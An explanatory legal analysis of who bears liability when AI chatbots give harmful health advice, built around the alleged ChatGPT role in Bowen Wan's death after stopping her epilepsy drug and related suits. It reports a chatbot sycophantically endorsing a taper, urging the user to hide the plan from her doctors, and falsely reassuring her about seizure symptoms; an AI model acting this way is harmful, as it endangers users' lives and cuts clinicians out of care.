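# Who Is Responsible When AI Guides Personal Health Decisions: Liability, Governance and the Role of Patients

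## How AI health advice reaches people and what the law asks when it goes wrong

AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, write answers to typed questions. People now use them to decide whether a pain can wait until Monday, whether two medicines are safe together, or whether they can lower a dose. Doctors and hospitals use related software for some of the same questions. Sometimes the answer is wrong and a person who follows it is harmed. Courts then have to decide who pays, using rules developed for doctors, hospitals and drug makers, not chatbot companies. Governments also have to decide, before any harm occurs, who may offer such advice, who should check the software, and how much say patients should have in both decisions. Most of the lawsuits so far are in the United States, where courts have not yet settled who is liable when a chatbot's medical advice causes harm.

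### Three routes from the software to the patient

Who is responsible depends a good deal on who stood between the software and the patient. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, a legal commentary from Harvard and Berkeley, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) distinguish two main routes and mention a narrower third.

AI health advice reaches people by two main routes. In the first, a clinician uses the AI. For example, a hospital doctor enters a prescription, and software in the electronic record flags a clash with a drug the patient already takes. The doctor accepts or overrides the flag, and the patient hears only from the doctor. The second route is direct advice, meaning health advice that an AI system gives to a person with no clinician in between. For example, a patient at home asks ChatGPT about the same two drugs and acts on the reply. The patient may well have a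 doctor, but that doctor may never hear of the exchange.

In the narrow route, the AI itself authorises a step in treatment. In a Utah pilot, a platform called Doctronic renews prescriptions for medicines on a fixed list, which excludes controlled drugs (those under special legal limits because of the risk of abuse). Its output is a prescription that a pharmacy can fill, not advice.

The table lists the parties in each chain. A developer is a company that builds an AI model or a product based on one. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or an app company, that offers someone else's model to its own users.

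| Route | Who decides last | Developer and deployer | Clinician | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician uses AI | The clinician | A software company supplies a hospital | Reads the output and can overrule it | Has written guidance with this use in mind |
| Direct advice | The patient | Often one company in both roles, as with ChatGPT | Absent, and often unaware | Acts mostly after harm |
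| AI authorises a step | The software, within set limits | Doctronic, in Utah's pilot | Wrote the earlier prescription | Agreed to the pilot in advance |

A clinician's involvement can also affect the developer's liability, because under the learned intermediary doctrine a maker can sometimes meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, issued guidance in 2024 on updates to AI-enabled devices and revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. Etkin and Joralemon point out that both documents assume the AI is used in a supervised clinic, and neither addresses a chatbot that advises patients on its own. Public authorities have therefore done the least in advance where no professional is involved, but in December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states and territories wrote to AI companies,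 linking chatbots to several deaths and warning that existing state law might make the companies liable.

### How many people act on the advice

Etkin and Joralemon cite a nationally representative 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, in which about a third of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about their health during the previous twelve months. In an older survey of 2,406 US adults, published in 2024 by Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of what it told them.

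The surveys suggest that many people act on direct advice from chatbots, but nobody has measured the number well. Multiplying the older survey's third by KFF's third would imply that about one American adult in ten has changed a medicine on a chatbot's advice. That estimate is unreliable because the surveys drew different samples two years apart, and people who took health questions to ChatGPT early may have been more willing than most to act on the answers. It also wouldn't show how many people were harmed, because the change could be anything from dropping a redundant painkiller to stopping an anti-seizure drug.

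Doctors know about only some of their patients' AI use. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, 30% believed that most patients use AI, while 29% said no patient had ever told them about using it.

Etkin and Joralemon think chatbot advice differs from the website printouts that patients have brought to appointments for decades, though they do not argue that chatbots are less accurate than a good medical website. A chatbot fits its answer to the person's own details, so the answer looks like individual counsel. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with and reassure the user at the expense of accuracy. The user can argue with the answer and ask for more, and people tend to resist correction of advice they have drawn out themselves. Patients also may not be able to tell good advice from bad. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues,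 lay participants could not reliably distinguish low-accuracy AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally. Still, Etkin and Joralemon note that a chatbot may give people who cannot reach or afford a doctor information they would otherwise go without.

### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, died in February 2026, aged 31, after coming off her epilepsy medicine on a schedule from ChatGPT. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. The New York Times published an investigation the same day, having obtained the complete record of her exchanges with the chatbot, more than 270,000 messages over three years. Most of what the public knows about those conversations comes from that investigation, and 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) gives a detailed account of it in Chinese.

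According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), Wan had had epilepsy since she was 14. Drugs that had once controlled it stopped working, and by 2021, when she went on medical leave, she sometimes had several seizures in a day. Her doctors discussed brain surgery. She rarely went out. In 2023 she began asking ChatGPT about relationships, insurance and disability benefits, and by 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week, in Chinese. She told it she saw it as a friend, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

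She was already in the habit of working around her doctor before she asked ChatGPT about her epilepsy drug. The first medicine she raised with it was an antidepressant, which she feared was dulling her mind. ChatGPT helped her draft a request to Nicholas Poolos, her epilepsy specialist at UW Medicine in Seattle. He agreed to adjust the drug but thought the dose she wanted was too low to work. ChatGPT suggested that she let him prescribe as he saw fit and then decide for herself how low to start. When she asked whether she could cut the pills without telling him, it answered "yes, you can absolutely do that", called the practice "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and assured her that some doctors tacitly permit it. Several medical professionals told the newspaper that they had never heard of such a thing.

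That drug, lamotrigine, was helping. Over about a year, as her doctors raised the dose, her seizures had fallen to a few a month. Then in November 2025, on her 31st birthday, she learned that Amazon would lay her off. She needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she worried that the drug was slowing her thinking and speech and would make her fail interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less. Its replies endorsed the idea, and as she kept asking, they gave new timetables for going from 400 mg a day to zero within weeks, with forecasts of how her speech would improve. The exchanges went on for hours. Early replies advised her to consult a doctor, but that advice gradually gave way to praise for managing her own medicine. When she said she distrusted her doctors, ChatGPT replied that doctors' advice often reflects a wish to avoid risk and may not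 be what suits her best. She kept the plan from her primary care doctor, and ChatGPT's replies approved of that too.

Within days she described trouble reading and gaps in her awareness. Once she was on the sofa with her computer and then found herself in bed, with no idea what had happened in between, much as in some of her earlier seizures. ChatGPT told her that she had trouble reading because her brain was moving from being controlled by the drug to controlling itself, and that the blank was a "low-power mode" before sleep. The Times counted at least 158 occasions when she expressed worry about the reduction. Some replies told her to consult a professional or trust her doctor. Many of the replies about dangerous symptoms did not, and one, which Colliander quotes, assured her that she had absolutely no reason to worry.

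Near the end she asked whether she should restart the drug and taper off more slowly. The AI told her to keep her dose at zero the next day. Another reply, in the translation Harrison Dupré gives, read "your speech is slow, your sleep is poor, you must persevere". In her last message, late on 11 February, she asked about a pain in her head, and the AI replied that it was not dangerous. Her body was found three days later.

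WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that the medical examiner dated the death to 12 February and gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors use that term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and an autopsy finds no other cause, whether or not anyone saw a seizure. Harrison Dupré's statement that Wan died of a seizure therefore goes further than the examiner did. Colliander also reports that the lamotrigine in her blood was at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level. This is good evidence that she had come off most of the drug, but it doesn't establish the cause of death on its own. Poolos told the Times that, in his opinion, it would have been malpractice for him to guide her off a drug that was plainly working, and that with her history he would never have considered tapering her off lamotrigine.

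The parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued in state court in San Francisco, naming OpenAI, three related companies and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their account is so far only allegation. They say ChatGPT laid out a taper of about 25 days and later sped it up. They also say it urged their daughter not to mention the plan at a medical appointment in late January, and praised her for declining a blood test there that would have revealed her drug level. They allege that her use of Chinese may have made the chatbot less likely to refuse. The legal claims are negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology, product liability, failure to warn, and wrongful death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* leads with the licensing claim. Benjamin Schenk, the family's lawyer, argues that ChatGPT practised medicine by diagnosing the daughter,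 writing a dose-by-dose schedule and adjusting it when she had seizures. The case has joined a coordinated group of ChatGPT suits before a single San Francisco judge.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the death heartbreaking and said that it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, one day after the estimated date of death. Pusateri said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, asking for missing background and telling people what to do next. He added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, though OpenAI believes it can help people understand health information, deal with insurance and prepare for appointments. The improvement in later models matters a great deal for future patients but does little to answer the parents' suit, which concerns what OpenAI did with the version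 their daughter used.

### What a court has to decide

People who sue over an injury or death most often sue in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. They have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage by showing that each is more likely than not.

Duty is the legal obligation to take care towards a particular person. A doctor owes it to a patient as soon as treatment begins, but it is less clear whether a chatbot company owes it to a user. Etkin and Joralemon note that courts have consistently held that manufacturers owe a duty directly to patients when there is no clinician between them. They regard it as unsettled which legal theory would extend that duty to AI developers.

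A breach is a failure to meet the standard of care, which is the level of care legally expected of a reasonable person or professional in the same position. For health professionals, the profession sets the standard, and negligence is called medical malpractice. A court asks whether a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and circumstances would have acted the same way. Poolos has largely answered that question for an epilepsy specialist. OpenAI will presumably want the court to ask instead what a reasonable software company would have done, with a vast number of users and no way to examine them. The parents' licensing claim is meant to avoid that comparison. If writing a taper schedule counts as practising medicine, OpenAI did it without a licence, and a court may treat the violation of the licensing law as the breach.

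Causation looks like the hardest part of the Wan case because the plaintiff has to prove two links: that stopping lamotrigine caused Wan's death, and that ChatGPT caused her to stop. The blood level and the timing support the first, and poorly controlled seizures are a known risk factor for SUDEP. But she had had severe epilepsy for years, and people who take their medicine faithfully sometimes die this way too. On the second link, Wan raised the idea of stopping herself, and a defence lawyer can argue that she would have done it without ChatGPT. That argument is weakened by an exchange near the end, when she asked about going back on the drug and ChatGPT answered that she should stay off it. At that point at least, she seems to have been inclined to restart it.

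A negligence claim requires damage, which is a loss that the law recognises, such as a death. Someone who reads a dangerous answer but ignores it has no claim, because they have suffered no such loss.

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. The parties argue instead over whether the product was defective, for instance in its design or warnings. The injured person still has to prove causation and damage. A court must also accept that a chatbot is a product, which one US federal court was willing to do in May 2025.

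### The responsibility gap

Even if both sides agreed on every fact about Wan's last weeks, it could still be hard to say who is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where many parties contribute to a harm but none clearly meets the usual conditions for blame. Roughly, those conditions are that a person had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, where it was heading. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 with learning machines in mind.

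No OpenAI employee wrote the line about low-power mode, and nothing public so far suggests that any of them read it while Wan was alive. The software that generated it has no legal personality and no money, so a court cannot order it to pay. Poolos had the knowledge to see the danger at once, but Wan, who controlled whether she took each pill, had not told him. She repeatedly voiced doubts, but each time she had a fluent, often soothing explanation in front of her, and by then she was having trouble reading and losing stretches of time.

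The gap may be narrower than that suggests. Negligence law does not generally require a defendant to have foreseen the exact way a harm came about, only harm of that general kind. OpenAI could not have predicted the sentence about low-power mode, but it could surely have predicted that some of its many users would ask for help coming off a drug they needed, and the attorneys general had sent their warning about chatbots and deaths the month before Wan began her taper. People can reasonably disagree about what a careful company should then have done. A family may also be compensated even if no one is found to blame, because strict liability makes a company pay without proof that it was careless, and an insurance scheme can pay an injured person when nobody was.

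Those who might answer for Bowen Wan's death are:

- OpenAI, which built GPT-4o and also ran the app, so that developer and deployer are the same company. The parents want Altman to answer personally as well.
- The public authorities that license medical practice and approve medical devices. They are not defendants, but direct advice of this kind reached her without their approval.
- Her doctors, whom the parents have not sued. The question about them would be whether a careful clinician in 2026 asks patients what a chatbot has told them about their medicines.
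- Wan herself, who decided to stop the drug and to keep quiet about it.
- Nobody in particular, if a fund or an insurer paid her parents without anyone having to prove fault.

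## The case for making the AI company pay

OpenAI comes first on that list because it had the most ways to prevent Bowen Wan's death. It both developed and deployed ChatGPT, so it controlled the model, the filters around it and the app. It also makes its money from ChatGPT's users and decides what the product will and won't do.

California judges have long given weight to this sort of argument. In 1963, the state's Supreme Court ruled in favor of a man injured by a home power tool, holding that makers of defective products should bear the cost of the injuries because the people who get hurt are powerless to protect themselves. Modern strict product liability grew largely out of that decision.

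A chatbot company's advantage over its users is, if anything, greater than a toolmaker's, because the company also holds the evidence. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment and could not retrieve the conversation.

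The company can also correct a fault for every user at once by changing the model, whereas a neurologist who reads about Wan can start asking only her own patients about chatbots. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, records that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update after finding it too sycophantic. In May 2026 the company announced a model with 71% fewer factual problems in health answers, by its own count, after more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses.

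One weakness in the argument is that OpenAI could see its chatbot's failures but doesn't necessarily do so. It stores the conversations but may not read them, and a user who dies cannot report what happened. DeVerna and colleagues note that someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. In Wan's case, at least, her own messages contained warning signs for weeks.

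### The health lawsuits

Wan's parents joined others who blame ChatGPT for a medical injury. No court has tested these people's allegations about their conversations with the chatbot.

Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025 from a mixture of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant drug with opioid-like effects. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from one of the groups representing them, makes the strongest accusation, that ChatGPT coached him to mix the drugs and volunteered a lethal dose. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* gives a slightly more balanced account. In that account, Nelson was nauseous after drinking and taking a lot of kratom, and asked whether Xanax might help. ChatGPT warned him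 that the mixture could be risky, though not that it could kill him, then gave doses anyway and suggested that he might add Benadryl. It never told him to get medical help. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, the parents' claims are defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed that July, lawyers for Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, describe a gradual change in ChatGPT's answers. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and advised him to see a professional. By the following February it was interpreting his prostate test and offering him a treatment plan, and had begun to leave out the advice to see a professional. It later diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate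 blood pressure and heart rate. It told him to stay in his recliner, and that his dizzy spells would not count as serious until he had had at least eight to ten more. When he mentioned a tender groin, it called this "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. He survived, and his doctors thought his immobility had probably brought it on.

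Winters has stronger medical grounds for linking the advice to the injury than Wan's parents do, because long immobility is a well-established cause of blood clots. Wan's parents have a fuller record of the conversations than most plaintiffs could expect. In both cases, the chatbot's early caution faded as the conversations went on.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, sued in the autumn of 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and set their doses, and reassured him when he went against his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Soon after he began consulting it, he was hospitalized with mental health problems.

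Most of these suits are being grouped into one proceeding. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The lawyers who requested the grouping had called it the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", since the early cases mostly concern suicide and delusion. OpenAI supported the request, while the father of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. Murphy also paused all argument about whether the complaints were legally sound until a trial judge took over. Winters and Wan's parents have since joined. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling in the proceeding on whether ChatGPT is a product, so the group's name shouldn't be read as a finding that it is one.

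On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, as Florida's attorney general had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents especially, by saying its products were safe and trustworthy when they were not. The alleged dangers include harmful medical advice and encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit makes the allegation about medical advice. OpenAI replied by pointing to its protections for children and said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

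A state that sues over deception avoids the hardest part of the Wan case, proving that a particular reply killed a particular person. But penalties in such suits normally go to the state, so a win for Iowa could change how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT without compensating injured patients.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, so Wan's parents first have to persuade a court that ChatGPT is one. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a judge agrees, the parents would have to rely on negligence and prove that the company was careless.

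Judges used to agree with software companies that software is not a product. Jamie Lanphear, a product-liability lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for the defence side, thinks that view is eroding, though not in any single direction. In 2023, a federal judge in California considered the disputed features of social media apps, such as parental controls, one by one and asked whether each resembled something tangible. A federal judge in Florida treated the whole dating app Grindr as a product because its owner had designed, mass-marketed and profited from it. Lanphear remarks that the same is true of books and newspapers. A California state judge held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service.

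The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. He had grown attached to a character on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented personalities. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Two months later she refused to let the company appeal the ruling before the case ended. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, reportedly settled with five families.

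Plaintiffs cite *Garcia* constantly, but it carries less legal weight than that suggests. Conway was deciding only whether the case could proceed, assuming Garcia's allegations were true. The case then settled, so no jury will hear it and no appeals court will review her ruling. Judges in San Francisco may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

An older case is less favorable to Wan's parents. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating what they had picked. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the contents of a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as instruments, much like a compass. A schedule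 of doses that changes whenever the user reports a symptom looks closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia, but a court could still see it as bad written advice.

This is why the plaintiffs' lawyers write much more about the chatbot's features than about what it said. They attack the flattery, the stored memories, the prompts that keep a conversation going and the lack of any automatic stop. But if Wan's parents are right, she died from following the chatbot's advice, so the lawyers have to show that these features produced that advice, and did so reliably enough to count as a design defect.

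### Two tests for a bad design

California lets an injured person prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than its ordinary users would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

The parents have a good argument to put to a jury under the consumer expectations test. Chatbot users know that chatbots make mistakes, but few would expect one to tell a woman with epilepsy that a blank in her memory was a "low-power mode" and to go on planning her withdrawal from the drug. OpenAI will probably answer that jurors may use this test only where everyday experience equips them to judge, a limit that the California Supreme Court set in a 1994 case about a car's crumpled floor. Hardly anyone has everyday experience of how a language model behaves after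 thousands of messages. But the court also said that a driver needs no engineering knowledge to know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, and the parents will argue that the failure in their daughter's case was just as obvious.

The risk-utility test calls for more technical arguments. In California, once the parents prove that the design caused the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury would weigh how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

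The plaintiffs' case is strongest on whether a safer design was feasible. Winters' lawyers allege that OpenAI could already end conversations automatically, and did so when users asked for copyrighted material. National Law Review raises a doubt about this argument, quoting Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. If engineers can't trace a reply to particular programming, they may struggle to name the design change that would have prevented it. But a separate program can screen the conversation, as the copyright block allegedly did, and stop it without anyone understanding why the model wrote what it wrote.

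How much users would lose depends on how broad the safeguard is. Winters wants chatbots to refuse all requests for diagnosis and treatment, which would also cut off people who have no doctor to ask. A jury might well decide that this harm outweighs the benefit. Wan's parents could ask for a much narrower safeguard that seems unlikely to hurt anyone. For example, the chatbot could explain what lamotrigine does but refuse to write a schedule for tapering the dose to zero, and it could tell the user to call a doctor once she reports losing stretches of time.

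EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the FDA's 2025 label for lamotrigine recommends stopping the drug in stages over at least two weeks, cutting the dose by roughly half each week. This helps OpenAI, because the plan that ChatGPT allegedly produced in mid-January ran for about 25 days and was slower than the label's minimum, at least until the later acceleration that the parents allege. But the label's timetable is meant for patients for whom stopping is a sensible decision. Wan's specialist would never have made that decision, because the drug was working. The parents therefore have a stronger case against ChatGPT's help with the decision to stop, and the reassurance that followed, than against the speed of the schedule.

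### Warnings

A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn users of a danger it knew or could have known about. Winters' lawyers quote the warning that ChatGPT displayed, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." They argue that a careful company would have said outright that ChatGPT's medical advice could be wrong and should not replace a doctor's.

After Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, a more specific problem than a general tendency to make mistakes. Wan began her taper five months later, and her conversations followed that pattern. A fixed warning label does little about a danger that increases as a conversation gets longer.

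The parents must still show that a better warning would have made a difference. Wan kept the plan from her doctors because she knew they would object, so another line of small print at the foot of the screen would probably have achieved nothing. But she repeatedly told ChatGPT that the reduction worried her, and a firm warning in reply, from the source she was relying on, might have worked. The company would have had to design the chatbot to give that warning, so the failure-to-warn claim is nearly the same as the design-defect claim here.

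### Carelessness

A negligence claim does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, so the parents can still pursue it if they lose the argument that ChatGPT is one. But they then have to prove that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable company.

Much of the pleading in these cases concerns the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Winters' lawyers allege that Altman personally sped it up, overruled the safety team and cut months of testing, which is their basis for suing him as an individual. The allegation would be damaging if true, but its link to Wan's death is indirect, because OpenAI had twenty months between the launch and her taper to find and fix whatever longer testing would have caught.

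OpenAI's conduct during those months may matter more. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then brought it back within days for paying subscribers who missed it. By January 2026, OpenAI had a successor available, had publicly admitted a problem with long conversations, and faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death. A jury could find that a careful company would by then have withdrawn the old model, or at least stopped it from answering questions about stopping medicines. OpenAI can answer that adults had asked for the model and that most of them used it without coming to harm.

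In another case, the company told a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker for health advice. The gunman was a third person who chose to attack others, whereas Wan was the user herself and described her symptoms to the product as they appeared.

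### The defences

Lanphear thinks causation may be OpenAI's best defence, because a company can point to the user's illness, their other sources of information and their failure to see a doctor. Evidence on how people use chatbot advice matters more to this defence than legal doctrine does. The other defences, if they worked, would end a case earlier or limit what the family could win.

**Section 230** of a 1996 US statute protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why people generally cannot sue Facebook over another user's post. A chatbot company can argue that the user's prompt shapes the reply, so the reply is partly the user's own content. DeVerna and colleagues regard the question as unsettled and want Congress to remove the immunity for harmful AI health content. The company's argument looks weak under the wording of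 the statute, because anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of it. Wan typed that she had lost some time, and the chatbot supplied the explanation that her brain was saving power.

Accounts of *Garcia* conflict on whether the court rejected a Section 230 defence. ArentFox Schiff says it did, while National Law Review describes only the arguments about speech and products, and treats Section 230 as a defence AI companies may still try. National Law Review is probably right, because Character Technologies appears not to have asked the judge for that immunity. If it didn't, *Garcia* does not settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies.

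Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment gives its users a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. A higher court might well decide that it is. Even if chatbot replies are speech, the protection has limits. A doctor who talks a patient into a fatal course of treatment usually can't escape a malpractice suit by saying she only used words. The First Amendment defence would be stronger against a ban on chatbots discussing lamotrigine than against a damages claim over one person's dosing plan.

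**Disclaimers and terms of use.** OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Companies say the same in their terms of use, often alongside limits on liability. Lanphear expects such terms to be central to any defence, but notes that a plaintiff can argue that the chatbot contradicted them during the conversation. Wan's record contains an unusually clear example, because the chatbot's replies approved of keeping her primary care doctor uninformed, whatever the terms said about consulting a professional. California courts have also long refused to let manufacturers use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries.

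In May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers that had appeared in the AI summaries in its search results. DeVerna and colleagues report that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements and did not accept its advice to verify results as an excuse. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not health, but its reasoning would apply to a chatbot's medical answers with little change.

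Withdrawing GPT-4o may help OpenAI oppose court orders about the model, such as the order Winters requested that would make the company destroy it. But the withdrawal doesn't defeat a claim for damages, just as a carmaker still owes damages for a crash after it discontinues the car.

The improvements in newer models may even count against OpenAI. California's rules of evidence bar plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the bar does not apply to strict liability. If the coordinated court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, Wan's parents can probably show the jury the newer models as evidence that a safer design was feasible. Otherwise, they may be unable to use the newer models to prove negligence.

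### Judging a chatbot as a doctor

DeVerna and colleagues instead recommend that legislators extend physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that people use for medical guidance. They point out that malpractice law determines who is responsible when a clinician's advice harms a patient, but nothing equivalent exists for a chatbot that does the same job.

Under such a malpractice standard, experts would compare ChatGPT's replies with what a reasonably prudent physician would have told the same patient, rather than debate filters, training and the cost of alternatives as they do under product law. OpenAI could no longer defend itself by showing that its competitors' chatbots were just as bad. The standard would also help Wan's parents, since her own specialist has already said that guiding her off the drug would have been malpractice.

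A court could hold the chatbot to the standard of a physician who had only the text of the conversation. This would weaken the objection that a chatbot, unlike a doctor, can't examine the patient. Doctors also give advice by telephone, and a prudent one who hears about dizzy spells and a newly tender groin tells the caller to come in.

It is harder to say when the standard should begin to apply. A doctor's duty begins when the doctor accepts a patient, but a chatbot conversation may move within an hour from a recipe to a general question about epilepsy drugs and then to a personal dosing plan. A rule that covered all three would treat even a cooking question about salt as a medical consultation. The standard should clearly cover the dosing plan, but legislators would have to decide how much of the earlier conversation it should also cover.

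The standard could also be too strict or too lenient. Courts judge doctors one patient at a time, so a chatbot that answered a hundred million health questions and erred less often than doctors would still give thousands of replies that no prudent doctor would give, and each one that hurt someone could support a claim. Under product law, courts assess the design as a whole, and the good answers count in its favour. The standard could be too lenient because malpractice, unlike strict liability, requires fault. California also caps malpractice damages for grief and suffering, at $650,000 for a death in 2026. If legislators replaced product liability with malpractice and applied the same cap, OpenAI might pay less than it would now. The proposal would therefore help patients most if it were added to product law instead of replacing it.

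### Legislation in Washington, Brussels and London

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define them as products and create a federal framework for suing over them. Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass, and like every pending bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would instead shield developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their tool, provided they publish certain details about their models. It would do little for a company that advises patients directly, because no professional is involved.

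The European Union has already passed a law on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, that treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it as an online service. It exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Companies cannot contract out of liability, and they remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates or by their failure to supply a necessary safety update. People can claim compensation for death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

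The rules on proof may matter more to patients than the definition. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the court finds a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, it presumes that the defect caused the harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

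If a patient in Lyon stopped an epilepsy drug on a chatbot's schedule in 2027 and died as Wan did, her family would not have to argue about whether the chatbot was a product. They could ask the court for its safety tests and the company's records of similar complaints. US plaintiffs can already get such evidence through ordinary pre-trial discovery, but many European courts have been slow to order it. The family would still have to satisfy the court that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the company could still try to show that the epilepsy would have killed her anyway. The company might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that the directive allows but individual countries may restrict. That defence would be difficult to sustain for sycophancy and for failures in long conversations,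 given what OpenAI has published about both.

The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It therefore doesn't cover GPT-4o as offered in the consumer app, which dropped the model long before that date. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, and has to hope that judges will interpret existing law broadly enough to cover the claim.

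In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help claimants in negligence-type suits. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure and presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Product claims therefore have common European rules on proof, but a claim that a hospital deployed a chatbot carelessly depends on national law.

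In England, a family like Wan's would probably have to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior judges and lawyers, has published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts, but they may well find it persuasive. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, strict liability for defective products is probably relevant only where AI forms part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. Otherwise, unless a contract provides differently, whoever suffers a loss that is nobody's fault must bear it.

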